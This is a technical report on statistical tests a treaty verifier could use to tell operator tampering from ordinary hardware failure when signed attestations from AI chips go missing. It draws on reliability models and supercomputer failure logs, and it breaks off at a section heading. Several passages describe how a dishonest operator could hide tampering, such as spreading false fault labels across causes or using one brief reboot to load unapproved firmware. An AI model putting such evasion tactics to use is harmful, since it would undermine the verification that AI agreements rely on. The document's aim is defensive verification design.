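# Statistical tests for telling tampering from random hardware failure when AI chip attestations go missing

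## What a missing attestation is and what a test can ask of it

An attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a computer chip about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) or its activity. Several proposed AI agreements would depend on such reports. A verifier (a government or an international body) would collect them from the data centres of an operator (a company or a rival state) to check that nobody there was training a forbidden model. But chips break, technicians restart servers and networks drop messages, so some reports will not arrive even when the operator is honest. A dishonest operator can also stop the reports and blame the hardware.

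A gap is an attestation that was due but did not arrive, or a record broken by a reset. Statistical tests compare a record of gaps with what ordinary failure would produce. They check for too many gaps, gaps bunched on certain machines or at certain times, and sudden changes in the rate. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run such tests on real attestation gaps. Most of the evidence about these tests comes from the failure logs of AI clusters and from other fields in which one party monitors another.

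### How a chip attests and how a gap appears

Nvidia's AI chips can already attest. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of these chips, each one has a secret identity key fused into its hardware. The chip derives a second key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs its reports with that key. Five certificates link the chip to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier checks this chain, then retrieves the report and compares its measurements and version numbers with the expected ones. To stop anyone from replaying an old report, a verifier can include a fresh random number, called a nonce, in each request and check that it comes back signed. Google does this across its own machines, according to its *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*.

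Commercial systems request a report only at certain moments. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that in Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which encrypts data while the chip works on it, the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch, and the chip releases its session keys only after the check succeeds. Google checks a machine at set points, including just before assigning it work. These checks are enough for a customer who wants to know whether a machine is safe to use now, but an arms-control verifier who wants to know what it did over a month needs reports due throughout that month.

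Four invented entries show what the verifier's record might look like. A node is one server, usually with eight AI chips.

| Gap began | Node | Rack | Duration | Operator's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 02:14 | 417 | 42 | 6 h 10 min | Memory fault, board replaced |
| 9 March, 10:00 | 231 to 240 | 24 | 45 min each | Firmware update |
| 17 March, 23:51 | 88 | 9 | 3 h 5 min | None given |
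| 21 March, 04:30 | 605 | 61 | Reset: time since boot back to zero | Software crash |

The verifier can take the times from its own clock and the node's identity from the signature on the surrounding reports. The rack number comes from a floor plan that inspectors can check. The last column comes only from the operator, and a dishonest operator will make its entries look plausible.

The record also needs a rule for counting gaps. If each chip reports hourly, an eight-chip server that is down for six hours misses 48 reports. Those missing reports have one cause, so they should count as one gap. Counting them separately would make any ordinary breakdown look like a suspicious cluster.

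### What verification proposals expect of the record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the firmware on each chip pause the chip's work at random moments and save a copy of the neural-network weights held in the chip's memory. The firmware would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy, which an inspector could match against the operator's account of its training runs. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each snapshot. The paper's worked example assumes 0.1 snapshots per chip per day.

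Random timing makes gaps harder to see. A chip in that example logs three snapshots in 30 days on average, but by chance about 5% of chips will log none. Among 8,000 chips, about 400 would end the month with an empty log despite working properly. Shavit gives two options for the hash. It can stay in protected memory on the chip until an inspector reads it, so no report is ever visibly late. Or the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. With the second option, a broken link leaves the operator unable to use the chip until somebody repairs the link.

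An operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, so Shavit proposes physical inspections as well as remote reports. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspector could find. The verifier would therefore also examine a random sample of chips, checking serial numbers and logs and looking for signs of tampering. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that just 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run that would take a single Nvidia H100 chip about 115,000 days.

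Shavit says little about broken chips. A directory of chip owners would record chips that are resold or damaged, and if one owner lost a large number "beyond recognition", the verifier could investigate whether the owner was lying. Shavit doesn't specify how many chips count as a large number. Still, the inspection scheme suggests a sensible use for a statistical test. A chip that has stopped reporting is usually still in its rack, where someone can inspect it, so a test can help decide which racks to visit first.

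Later proposals treat missing time as a quantity to account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to show that approved firmware was running the whole time. The verifier could send queries at random times and demand fast answers. The chip could keep a counter that advances whenever it runs without properly signed firmware, or a log of the time since it last started. Electricity meters could confirm continuous operation from outside. The paper also discusses expiring licences, under which a chip loses some functions if no confirmation of its reports arrives.

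Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence. The verifier first asks for clarification. It can then investigate particular facilities more intensively, seek more intrusive access, demand that some clusters shut down while it investigates, or impose part of a penalty. A statistical alarm about missing attestations would justify asking for clarification and perhaps investigating particular facilities more intensively.

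The most direct treatment of the problem is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, an undated working paper by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It puts the monitoring outside the chip, in devices that copy network traffic and send hashes of it to the verifier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway of this kind. The verifier would notice if the hashes stopped. If it later challenged the operator to produce the data behind a hash and the operator could not, the operator would fail outright. A failed recalculation is less clear, since the mismatch may come from cheating, a cosmic ray or a software error and does not show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Monitoring deters less if an operator can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but false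 alarms will wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every bug as a treaty violation. Cankaya therefore wants tests before deployment to identify the usual false positives and their causes, and a procedure agreed in advance for deciding between error and malice.

The same design includes an agreed limit on the rate of faults, but its purpose is to protect the operator from a verifier that leaks information by deliberately making its equipment fail, one bit per fault. An agreement could easily include a similar limit on the operator's gaps, but the number would be hard to choose without good data on accidental failures.

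Some proposals reduce the need to explain a gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification. It adopts a rule from an earlier draft agreement that where verification cannot give assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off and the verifier must keep checking that it stays off. A chip that cannot attest would therefore be switched off, whatever the reason. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned and undated proposal for enforcing export controls, is less strict. Regulators would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, and owners would have to report events, such as resale or decommissioning, that legitimately take a chip offline.

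### What is in use by late 2026

Attestation is an ordinary security tool, and much of the hardware for a broader scheme already exists. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters for operations, memory accesses and power use that regulators could adapt, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nvidia also sells customers a remote monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and which tracks chip performance across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (30 November 2026) reported that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must now use the tool to prove where their chips are.

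The Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill that would require chips to be tracked, is under consideration for the annual defence bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow tracking through facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. (A "company attestation" is a firm's statement and need not involve cryptography.) The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University recommended a central system of location signals in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

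These measures cover only a chip's location, not what it has been doing. The strictest option in the bill would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, so a missing signal from a chip that stays off would not count as a gap.

### Three explanations of a gap

The first explanation is a fault. Memory fails, a cable comes loose, a driver crashes, or the network between the chip and the verifier goes down while the chip runs normally. Faults in shared equipment, such as a switch or a power feed, interrupt many nodes at once.

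The second cause is routine work by the operator. Technicians update firmware, swap parts and move servers, often one rack at a time and during working hours. The resulting gaps are therefore intentional but innocent.

The third is tampering, in which the operator causes the gap, or uses it, to escape the agreement. The missing hours alone may gain it little. Suppose 150 nodes with eight chips each go missing for six hours in a month. That comes to 300 chip-days, compared with 115,000 in Shavit's example of a large training run. The greater risk is that the operator uses the gap to disable the feature that admits only approved firmware, or to extract the chip's signing key. With that key, as Scher and Thiergart warn, it could forge the chip's location from then on without needing further gaps.

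When a machine fails attestation, Google withholds customer work from it and alerts a repair system, which tries to reinstall the machine's software. Google says that malice might be behind some failures but that bugs in software rollouts cause most of them, and it automatically halts any rollout that produces a rising number. It gives no counts. Google also runs the machines it checks, so a treaty verifier can learn little from that proportion about an operator with a motive to cheat. But for any operator, one faulty update can cause sudden failures across many machines without any tampering.

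### What a test measures

The example fleet is an invented cluster of 1,000 nodes with eight chips each, in 100 racks of ten nodes. When nobody is tampering, it produces an average of five gaps a day, or about one per node every 200 days. The rate is a round number for easy arithmetic, and real clusters have their own rates.

The simplest model of such gaps is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the expected number of gaps is m, the probability of seeing exactly n is e⁻ᵐmⁿ/n!. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from their average, is the square root of m. In 30 days the example fleet should have about 150 gaps, with a standard deviation of about 12, so a count of 140 or 165 would be unremarkable.

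Suppose the verifier counts 180. The p-value, which is the probability of a count at least that high if the model is right, is then about 0.009. It is not the probability that the operator is innocent, and confusing the two has caused harm in criminal trials.

A verifier needs to choose an alarm threshold before the data arrive. If the threshold is 171 gaps a month, an honest operator will trigger the alarm in about 5% of months, which is the false-alarm rate. Over twelve months, that operator has a 46% chance of at least one alarm. The test's power is the chance of an alarm when tampering is present. If tampering adds one gap a day on average, raising the expected monthly total to 180, the power is about 76%. A higher threshold would reduce both the false-alarm rate and the power.

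The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one explanation divided by their probability under another. A count of 180 gaps is about 17 times as probable under tampering, where the expected total is 180, as under business as usual, where it is 150. This ratio compares tampering only with business as usual. Suppose the operator was instead replacing faulty cables that month, and the work also added one gap a day. The expected total would again be 180, so the likelihood ratio between tampering and cable replacement would be exactly 1, and the count would not help to distinguish them.

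More extreme data do not solve this problem. The firmware update in the table interrupted all ten nodes of one rack on the same morning. A rack in the example fleet averages 0.05 gaps a day, so under the Poisson model the chance of ten or more in one day is about 3 in 10²⁰. The test firmly rejects randomness, even though the cause was authorized maintenance. The tiny p-value rules out only independent gaps at a constant rate, an assumption that maintenance breaks every week. To separate tampering from maintenance, the verifier needs a feature of the record that differs between them, such as whether the operator announced the work beforehand or whether inspectors find the replaced part.

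## Failure models from reliability engineering and how far they carry over

The Poisson process is the simplest natural-failure model, a probability model of how attestation gaps arise when nobody tampers. Reliability engineers have richer models, but they built them for owners who want accurate data on their own failures. They also use different models for parts that technicians discard after a failure, such as memory modules, and systems that technicians repair, such as nodes. NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* warns against mixing the two.

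### How long a part lasts

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a part fails, given that it has worked until then. In the exponential model this rate is a constant, λ, and the probability that the part fails by time t is F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt). If a node in the example fleet follows this model, λ is 0.005 a day, and the node has a 14% chance of a gap in the next 30 days, whether it last broke down yesterday or a year ago.

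NIST defends the exponential model for the long middle stretch of a product's life, after early defects and before wear-out, and for failures whose causes, such as cosmic rays, arrive at a constant rate. Some gaps in attestation records will have causes like these, but firmware updates, which also cause gaps, don't arrive at a constant rate because technicians schedule them.

The Weibull model lets the hazard change with age. The probability of failure by age t is F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^k), where α sets the time scale and k is the shape parameter. The hazard rate is (k/α)(t/α)^(k−1). It falls with age if k is below 1, as when manufacturing defects cause early failures, and rises if k is above 1, as when parts wear out. If k equals 1, the hazard is constant and the model is exponential.

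The shape affects which gaps look suspicious. Schroeder and Gibson, in *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems*, found shapes of 0.7 to 0.8 in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. If the intervals between a node's gaps still average 200 days but have a shape of 0.7, the chance of a second gap within a week of a repair is 11%, against 3% under the exponential model. A verifier that assumed a constant hazard would suspect many nodes that had simply failed again soon after a repair.

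A falling hazard can also come from a mixture of machines with different failure rates. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes a simulator of AI clusters that divides servers into "good" and "bad". All servers have random failures, but bad servers also have systematic failures, which recur on the same machine and have causes such as manufacturing variation. In the hypothetical default settings, each server has random failures at a rate of 1% a day, 15% of servers are bad, and the bad servers have systematic failures at five times the random rate.

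With those settings, the bad servers cause about half of all failures. Each server's hazard is constant until someone repairs it, but the average hazard among servers that have not yet failed falls from 1.75% a day at the start to about 1.04% after 60 days, because the bad servers tend to fail first. A fitted shape below 1 therefore doesn't prove that any machine is improving with age. The differences between servers also mean that an honest fleet can have a few nodes with many gaps.

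Pattabiraman and colleagues model failures with an exponential distribution by default because it needs only one parameter, and offer Weibull and lognormal distributions as options. They doubt that the traditional life cycle, with systematic failures mostly at the beginning and end, still describes modern hardware well. Complex chips are hard to test thoroughly before use, so systematic failures now appear throughout their service life.

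### Several causes at once

A node can fail because of its memory, a cable or a driver. The competing-risks model gives each cause its own hazard. It assumes that the causes act independently and that the first to occur stops the node, so the hazards add: h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … The probability that cause j has stopped the node by time t is the integral of hⱼ(u)S(u) from 0 to t, where S(u) is the probability that the node is still working at u. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) applies a model of this type to graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer, with hazards that depend on a chip's cabinet and its position inside it.

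Tampering would add one more hazard to the sum. The times of the gaps reveal only the total hazard, so the verifier needs the operator's labels to separate the causes. Even false labels can make tampering easier to detect. Suppose memory faults normally account for two of the example fleet's five daily gaps, and the operator adds one deliberate gap a day and blames memory. Over 30 days, the expected number of memory gaps rises from 60 to 90, an increase of 3.9 standard deviations. The expected total rises from 150 to 180, an increase of only 2.4 standard deviations. An operator could avoid making one cause stand out by spreading its false labels over all the causes in proportion to their usual rates.

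The independence assumption also fails if an operator exploits real faults. The operator can wait for a memory module to break and then keep the node offline longer than the repair takes. This lengthens one gap in the attestations without changing the number of gaps.

### What a repair does to a node

*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes two extreme kinds of repair. A perfect repair makes the system as good as new. The intervals between failures are then independent draws from a single distribution, and the failures form a renewal process. A minimal repair returns the system to its condition just before the failure, so the hazard continues from its level at that point. The failures then form a Poisson process whose rate changes over time. Other models fall between these extremes. In Brown and Proschan's model, each repair is perfect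 with probability p and minimal otherwise.

Most repairs to a node are probably closer to minimal repair than to perfect repair. A reboot after a software crash changes no hardware, and a technician who replaces one of eight chips leaves seven old ones in place. Replacing the whole server is close to a perfect repair. The verifier can independently confirm that a chip was replaced, because the new chip signs its reports with a different key.

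The best-known model with a changing failure rate is the power law, also called the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model. The expected number of failures by time t is M(t) = at^b, and the failure rate is abt^(b−1), which falls over time if b is below 1 and rises if b is above 1. Some engineers call this a "Weibull process" because the time to the first failure has a Weibull distribution. NIST advises against the name because it can lead people to confuse this model, which describes the repeated failures of a repaired system, with the Weibull model for the lifetimes of parts that are discarded when they fail.

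Suppose the example fleet is new and averages five gaps a day over its first year, with b = 0.7. It should have about 317 gaps in its first 30 days and 106 in its last 30. The threshold of 171 gaps a month, set for a steady fleet, would almost certainly trigger an alarm in the first month even without tampering. In the last month, it would more often than not miss an operator that added 60 gaps.

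The power law assumes a smooth trend. That is reasonable for a fleet whose technicians are gradually fixing early problems, but a firmware release or a new type of work can change the rate abruptly.

### Pooling the whole fleet

If a verifier pools the gaps from every node, the individual patterns matter much less. The Palm–Khintchine theorem applies to a growing number of independent renewal processes whose individual rates shrink so that the total rate stays at λ. Over any fixed period, the pooled events approach a Poisson process with rate λ, even if no single process is Poisson. In a short period, nearly every event comes from a different node, so the time of one event gives almost no information about the time of the next.

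The Poisson approximation requires the nodes to be independent and each to have few gaps in the period. Adding nodes does not offset the error from using a longer period. Xia notes in *On superposition of independent point processes* that the approximation does not improve as the number of processes increases. If every node in an established fleet has Weibull-distributed intervals between gaps, with a mean of 200 days and a shape of 0.7, the variance of the fleet's count exceeds the Poisson value by about 3% for daily counts and 23% for 30-day counts, whether the fleet has 1,000 nodes or 100,000. The Poisson model is therefore very good for daily counts but only fair for monthly ones.

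Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem for the Poisson approximation. Chen's *Poisson process approximation for superposition of point processes* gives a limit on the error that depends partly on the covariances between the processes, which measure how far they rise and fall together. Nodes that share a switch or power feed belong to one failure domain, a set of machines that can fail together, so their covariances can be large. Schroeder and Gibson found that more than 30% of the intervals between failures in one Los Alamos cluster's early years were zero, because two or more nodes had failed at the same moment.

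Suppose that four of the example fleet's five daily gaps are independent, and the rest come from power failures that occur on average three times a month across the fleet and each take down a rack of ten nodes. The expected monthly total is still 150, but the standard deviation rises from 12 to about 20. An honest operator would then reach the threshold of 171 in about 16% of months instead of 5%.

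The verifier can fix most of this by counting simultaneous gaps in one failure domain as a single event. But an operator that tampers with a whole rack at once would then add only one event to the count.

### Records in which most nodes never fail

In a 30-day record of the example fleet, about 860 of the 1,000 nodes have no gap. Statisticians call these observations censored because the verifier knows that each node ran for at least 30 days but not when its next gap will come.

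Leaving out the nodes that had no gap would badly distort the estimate. Under the exponential model, the nodes that do have a gap wait about 15 days on average for the first one, because the record stops at 30 days. An analyst who used only those nodes would estimate one gap per node every 15 days, when the true figure is one every 200. The correct calculation uses the probability density of the failure time for each node that failed, and the probability of surviving the whole period for each node that did not. For the exponential model, this amounts to dividing the number of gaps by the total running time, so 150 gaps over 30,000 node-days gives a rate of 0.005 per node per day.

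Nodes without gaps add little precision to the estimated gap rate. According to NIST, precision depends on the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. With 150 gaps, the verifier can estimate the fleet's gap rate to within about 8% (one standard error), but it can learn almost nothing about the rate of any one node.

These calculations also assume that the time when observation of a node ends is unrelated to when the node would later fail. This holds if records stop at the end of each month, but it may not hold if they stop because the operator retired the node. If the operator removes nodes that it expects to fail or wants to hide, the remaining nodes will make the fleet look more reliable than it is.

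### Checking a model against the record

A probability plot is the quickest check. For the Weibull model, ln(−ln(1 − F(t))) equals k ln t − k ln α, so plotting the left side against ln t should give points near a straight line with slope k. The analyst sorts the n lifetimes and estimates F at the i-th failure as (i − 0.3)/(n + 0.4). NIST simulated 20 lifetimes with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 500 hours, and ended the test at 500 hours, after ten failures. The fitted line gave a shape of 1.46, close to the true value, and a scale of 657 hours, about 30% too high.

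The Anderson–Darling test measures how well a model fits the data, so the analyst doesn't have to judge the fit by eye. It adds up the squared differences between the observed and predicted F, with extra weight at the two ends. The standard test needs complete lifetimes, but most single-node lifetimes are censored. Pooled records suit it better because 150 gaps across a fleet give 150 complete intervals and only one unfinished interval at the end.

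If the rate changes over time, the verifier can rescale the clock by replacing each time t with M(t), the number of gaps expected by then. If a Poisson model with that rate is correct, the intervals between gaps on the new scale are independent and exponential with a mean of 1. In the new fleet with b = 0.7, gaps come about every 2.3 hours in the first month and every 6.8 hours in the last. On the rescaled clock, the average interval is 1 in both months, so the verifier can apply a probability plot or the Anderson–Darling test to the whole year. The verifier should estimate M(t) from earlier data or other fleets, because fitting it to the record under suspicion would make steady tampering part of the expected rate.

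The Laplace test is used to detect a trend in the rate of gaps. If N gaps occur at an average time T̄ in a record of length τ, the statistic is U = √(12N) × (T̄/τ − ½). If the gaps follow a constant-rate Poisson process, U falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. If the example fleet's 150 gaps occur on average 16.5 days into a 30-day record, U is 2.12, which suggests that the rate is rising.

This result can be misleading if the gaps do not follow a Poisson process. *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 2019) explains that the Laplace test often indicates a trend where none exists if the intervals vary more than exponential ones. The Lewis–Robinson test corrects for this by dividing U by the intervals' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean). If that coefficient is 1.3 in the example, the statistic drops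 to 1.63 and the apparent trend is no longer significant. The corrected test is safer because shared causes could easily produce such variation in a gap record.

Neither test is much use when the rate falls and then rises again, because the fall and the rise cancel out. Kvaløy and Lindqvist suggested a trend test based on the Anderson–Darling statistic in *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data* (1998). Their 2019 version no longer requires a Poisson process, and in simulations it detected a fall followed by a rise, which the Lewis–Robinson test did not.

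With few events, the choice of test can change the conclusion. NIST lists ten failures of a prototype during 1,500 hours of testing, while engineers fixed faults as they found them. A test designed for power-law trends gives a 1.1% probability that chance alone would produce an improvement this strong. For the same ten failure times, the Laplace test gives about 9% (statistic −1.33). The verifier should therefore choose its test before it sees the record.

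### Gap durations and quick resets

An operator can prolong real faults without adding gaps, so the verifier also needs to examine how long gaps last. The usual model for repair times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed. If the median is m and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ, the mean is m × exp(σ²/2), so long repairs can pull the mean far above the median. Schroeder and Gibson compared four distributions with the Los Alamos repair times, and the lognormal fitted best.

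The table gives their medians and means. The last column uses a lognormal curve with the same median and mean to estimate how many repairs would last longer than 6 hours 10 minutes, the duration of the invented memory fault on node 417.

| Cause | Median repair (minutes) | Mean repair (minutes) | Estimated share longer than 6 h 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 64 | 342 | 17% |
| Software | 33 | 369 | 14% |
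| Network | 70 | 247 | 15% |
| Environment, such as a power cut | 269 | 572 | 40% |
| Human error | 44 | 163 | 9% |

The length of a single gap is weak evidence of its cause, since six hours is plausible for every cause in the table. A group of gaps is more informative. Suppose an operator blames hardware for 20 gaps whose geometric mean is three hours. If they were ordinary hardware repairs, the geometric mean should be near 64 minutes, and the probability of it being three hours or more is about 0.6%.

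Durations can also be too similar. Only about 5% of hardware repairs should last between 40 and 50 minutes, so 20 in a row would suggest a scripted procedure. That procedure might be legitimate, like the firmware update on rack 24 that took every node offline for 45 minutes.

The lognormal curve also underestimates extreme cases. The standard deviation of the Los Alamos hardware repair times was 12 times their mean, while the curve in the table implies about five times. A verifier would do better to compare new gaps directly with a large set of past repairs. The set should be recent, because the Los Alamos data end in 2005, and it should measure the time until reports resume, which may include waiting for a spare part or for the operator to need the node again.

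Repair practices have changed too. In AIReSim, most failed servers need only an automated repair, which takes two hours on average by default, while manual repairs average two days. Both durations are exponentially distributed, but the mixture produces many short gaps and a few very long ones. The simulator also allows for wrong diagnoses, in which staff take a healthy server offline. Finding nothing wrong with such a server is therefore not evidence of tampering.

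Quick resets need their own model. If a chip reports once an hour and a reboot takes eight minutes, the reboot has only a 13% chance of causing a missed report. Otherwise, the only sign of the reboot is that the chip's time since boot has restarted from zero. The verifier then knows that the interruption fell between two reports, but not how long it lasted. The Los Alamos records don't show how long quick resets typically last, because they include only failures that needed a system administrator. The verifier should therefore count resets separately, with their own rate, and apply the duration test only to longer outages.

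It also needs to define a reset carefully. Pattabiraman and colleagues explain that when one server fails during a large training run, the whole job has to restart from its last saved state. If the record counted the restart on each server as a reset, a single fault could produce 4,096 resets at once. Using time since boot avoids this problem, because a job can restart without rebooting the servers. But an operator that wants to load unapproved firmware may need only one reboot lasting a few minutes, which the duration test would not flag.

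## What failure logs from large clusters show

Several supercomputer centres and AI companies have let researchers analyse the failure logs they keep to run their machines. The logs record failed nodes, crashed jobs or chip errors, some of which would not interrupt a chip's signed reports, but they show how failures behave when the operator has no inspector to evade. In logs from the 1990s to 2026, failures depart from a Poisson process, often by enough to make an honest operator look guilty of tampering.

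### Counting each failure once

Nvidia's driver writes chip errors to the node's log as numbered codes, and a faulty chip can repeat the same code many times within seconds. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed these codes on Delta, a large AI system at the University of Illinois. They merged identical lines from one chip that came within five seconds of each other. A window shorter than five seconds left more duplicates, while a longer one barely changed the counts. The final version of the study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), covers 448 A100 chips over 895 days and 608 newer H100 chips over 146 days.

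The right window for merging repeated errors depends on the monitoring system. On Theta, a 4,392-node supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, diagnostic tools probed each broken part about once a minute and logged the error again every time. Brown, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing a Lifetime of Failures on a Cray XC40 Supercomputer*, therefore merged errors up to 70 seconds apart. The rule that counts a dead node's missed reports as one gap also prevents one failure from being counted several times.

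Even after merging, errors far outnumber likely attestation gaps. Delta's A100 nodes had 14,821 critical errors, or one per node every 154 hours. Many did little damage. Delta's engineers considered most errors in NVLink, which connects the chips in a node, benign. Other errors force a restart. The A100 has a small processor that takes over some of the driver's work, and this processor failed to respond 3,857 times. Engineers have to reset the chip or reboot the node to clear such an error, although some of the 3,857 were repeats of an error that nobody had yet cleared.

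The outages varied widely in length. After one of these errors, Delta's engineers stopped sending new jobs to the node, let the running ones finish and then rebooted it, which took 23 hours in all. Among the H100 nodes, one uncorrectable memory error led to about 19 hours of downtime and another to two minutes. A node waiting for its last jobs to finish may keep attesting until it reboots. The verifier would then see only a reset, many hours after the fault that led to it.

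Delta's staff replaced only four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. Most interruptions that don't involve tampering will therefore leave no replaced part for an inspector to check.

### Repeat failures and bad nodes

Much of what researchers know about repeat failures comes from Los Alamos, where 22 systems recorded about 23,000 failures between 1996 and 2005 that Schroeder and Gibson later analysed. An automated monitor alerted staff whenever a node went down, so few failures are likely to be missing. If the intervals between a node's failures followed an exponential distribution, their variance would equal the square of their mean. On one node that Schroeder and Gibson examined closely, the variance was 3.9 times the squared mean in the early years and 1.9 times in the later ones.

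In the later years, even the combined failures of all 49 nodes in that system did not follow a Poisson process. The times between them fitted a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.78, whereas a Poisson process would give 1. The Palm–Khintchine theorem gives little reason to expect a Poisson process here, because this system had few nodes with many failures each.

El-Sayed and Schroeder's *Reading between the lines of failure logs* (2013) measured repeat failures directly, using nine years of data from ten Los Alamos clusters. In the seven clusters built from four-processor nodes, a node had a 0.31% chance of failing on a random day and a 7.2% chance in the 24 hours after a failure, about 23 times as high. The chance was 2.0% in a random week and 15.6% in the week after a failure. A Weibull model with a shape parameter of 0.7 and the same average failure rate would give only about 2% for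 the next day and 7.5% for the next week, so its falling hazard does not account for all the repeat failures.

A verifier that assumed a Poisson process could mistake repeated hardware failures for tampering. Under that assumption, fewer than one of the example fleet's 150 gaps a month, on average, would be followed by another gap on the same node within 24 hours. At the Los Alamos repeat rate, about 11 would be. The probability of 11 or more under the Poisson model is about 5 in 10 billion, yet failed repairs alone could cause them.

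Repetition was most striking for memory failures. A small node had a 0.21% chance of one in a random week, but a 20% chance in the week after a memory failure. El-Sayed and Schroeder concluded that the usual cause was defective hardware, since random events such as cosmic rays should not strike the same node again so soon. Because cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, they also compared the failures with neutron counts from a station in Colorado. Months with more neutrons did not have more memory failures, although they had slightly more processor failures in three of the four systems checked. These findings weaken the cosmic-ray argument for the exponential model.

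Some nodes also fail far more often than others. In each of the three largest Los Alamos systems, node 0 had by far the most failures, with 19 times the average in one system and more than 30 times in another. Staff explained that node 0 usually had a special role, such as handling logins or launching jobs. But even after excluding node 0, El-Sayed and Schroeder rejected the hypothesis that all nodes failed at the same rate. Schroeder and Gibson found that three nodes used for visualization made up 6% of one system but had 20% of its failures.

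Bad nodes account for part of the 23-fold rise after a failure, because a node that has just failed is more likely than average to be a bad one. Extra gaps caused by a failed repair should stop once the node is repaired properly, but a login node may have extra gaps for years. The verifier therefore needs to know what each node is for, and should compare login nodes with other login nodes.

A node's failure rate also depends on how people use it. El-Sayed and Schroeder compared the 50 heaviest users of two systems and found that some had significantly more node failures per processor-day than others, even after excluding crashes caused by the users' own software. One possible reason is that some programs exercise faulty hardware or buggy system software more than others.

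The same study gives a small example of how assuming a Poisson process can produce a false lead. The researchers used regression to test whether a node's temperature, usage and position in its rack predicted its number of outages. In a Poisson regression, a node's maximum temperature appeared to matter (p = 0.04). In a negative binomial regression, which allows for overdispersion (counts that vary more than a Poisson process predicts), the p-value for temperature rose to 0.28. The usage measures were significant in both regressions.

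Some nodes also fail repeatedly in much newer hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 55 days of data from a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 nodes. Lablup could use error codes to trace ten failures, each to a particular node and time. One node had three of the ten, spread over six weeks, and another had two on the same day. If ten failures landed at random on 63 nodes, some node would have at least three only about 3% of the time.

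The cluster's staff also kept certain nodes out of large training jobs, often because they suspected the nodes were slow. Three nodes accounted for more than half of these exclusions over 73 days. Staff usually excluded a node by giving it a small job of its own, so it would probably have kept attesting. But if an operator switched suspect nodes off instead, the resulting gaps in attestation would be deliberate and concentrated on a few machines, even though no one had tampered with them.

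### Failures that share a cause

At Los Alamos, a failure also raised the risk for neighbouring nodes. A small node's chance of failing rose to 1.2%, about four times the usual figure, the day after another node in the same rack failed. The increase for nodes elsewhere in the same system was much smaller, and El-Sayed and Schroeder could not distinguish it from chance.

Power problems had the longest effects. After an environmental failure, usually a power problem, a small node had a 47% chance of failing again within a week. About a quarter of the nodes affected by a power outage or spike needed unscheduled hardware maintenance within a month, nearly 90 times the normal proportion. One power cut can therefore cause many simultaneous attestation gaps, followed by occasional further gaps for weeks. The verifier might count the simultaneous gaps as a single event if the nodes share a failure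 domain, but this would not account for the later gaps.

Cui and colleagues list eight system-wide outages on Delta between January 2022 and May 2024. Three came from network problems, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. For most of Theta's life, its operators took the whole machine offline every other Monday. Brown and colleagues usually left out errors from such periods because maintenance and diagnostic work create errors of their own. A verifier could also exclude announced maintenance from its counts, but it would then need another way to detect tampering during those hours.

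A shared cause may also be administrative. After staff replaced hardware in the B200 cluster, nobody renewed the chips' licences, so the affected nodes could not rejoin the pool. A training job that needed 60 nodes failed to restart for hours. Verification schemes that rely on expiring licences would create more chances for this kind of mistake.

### Rates that drift

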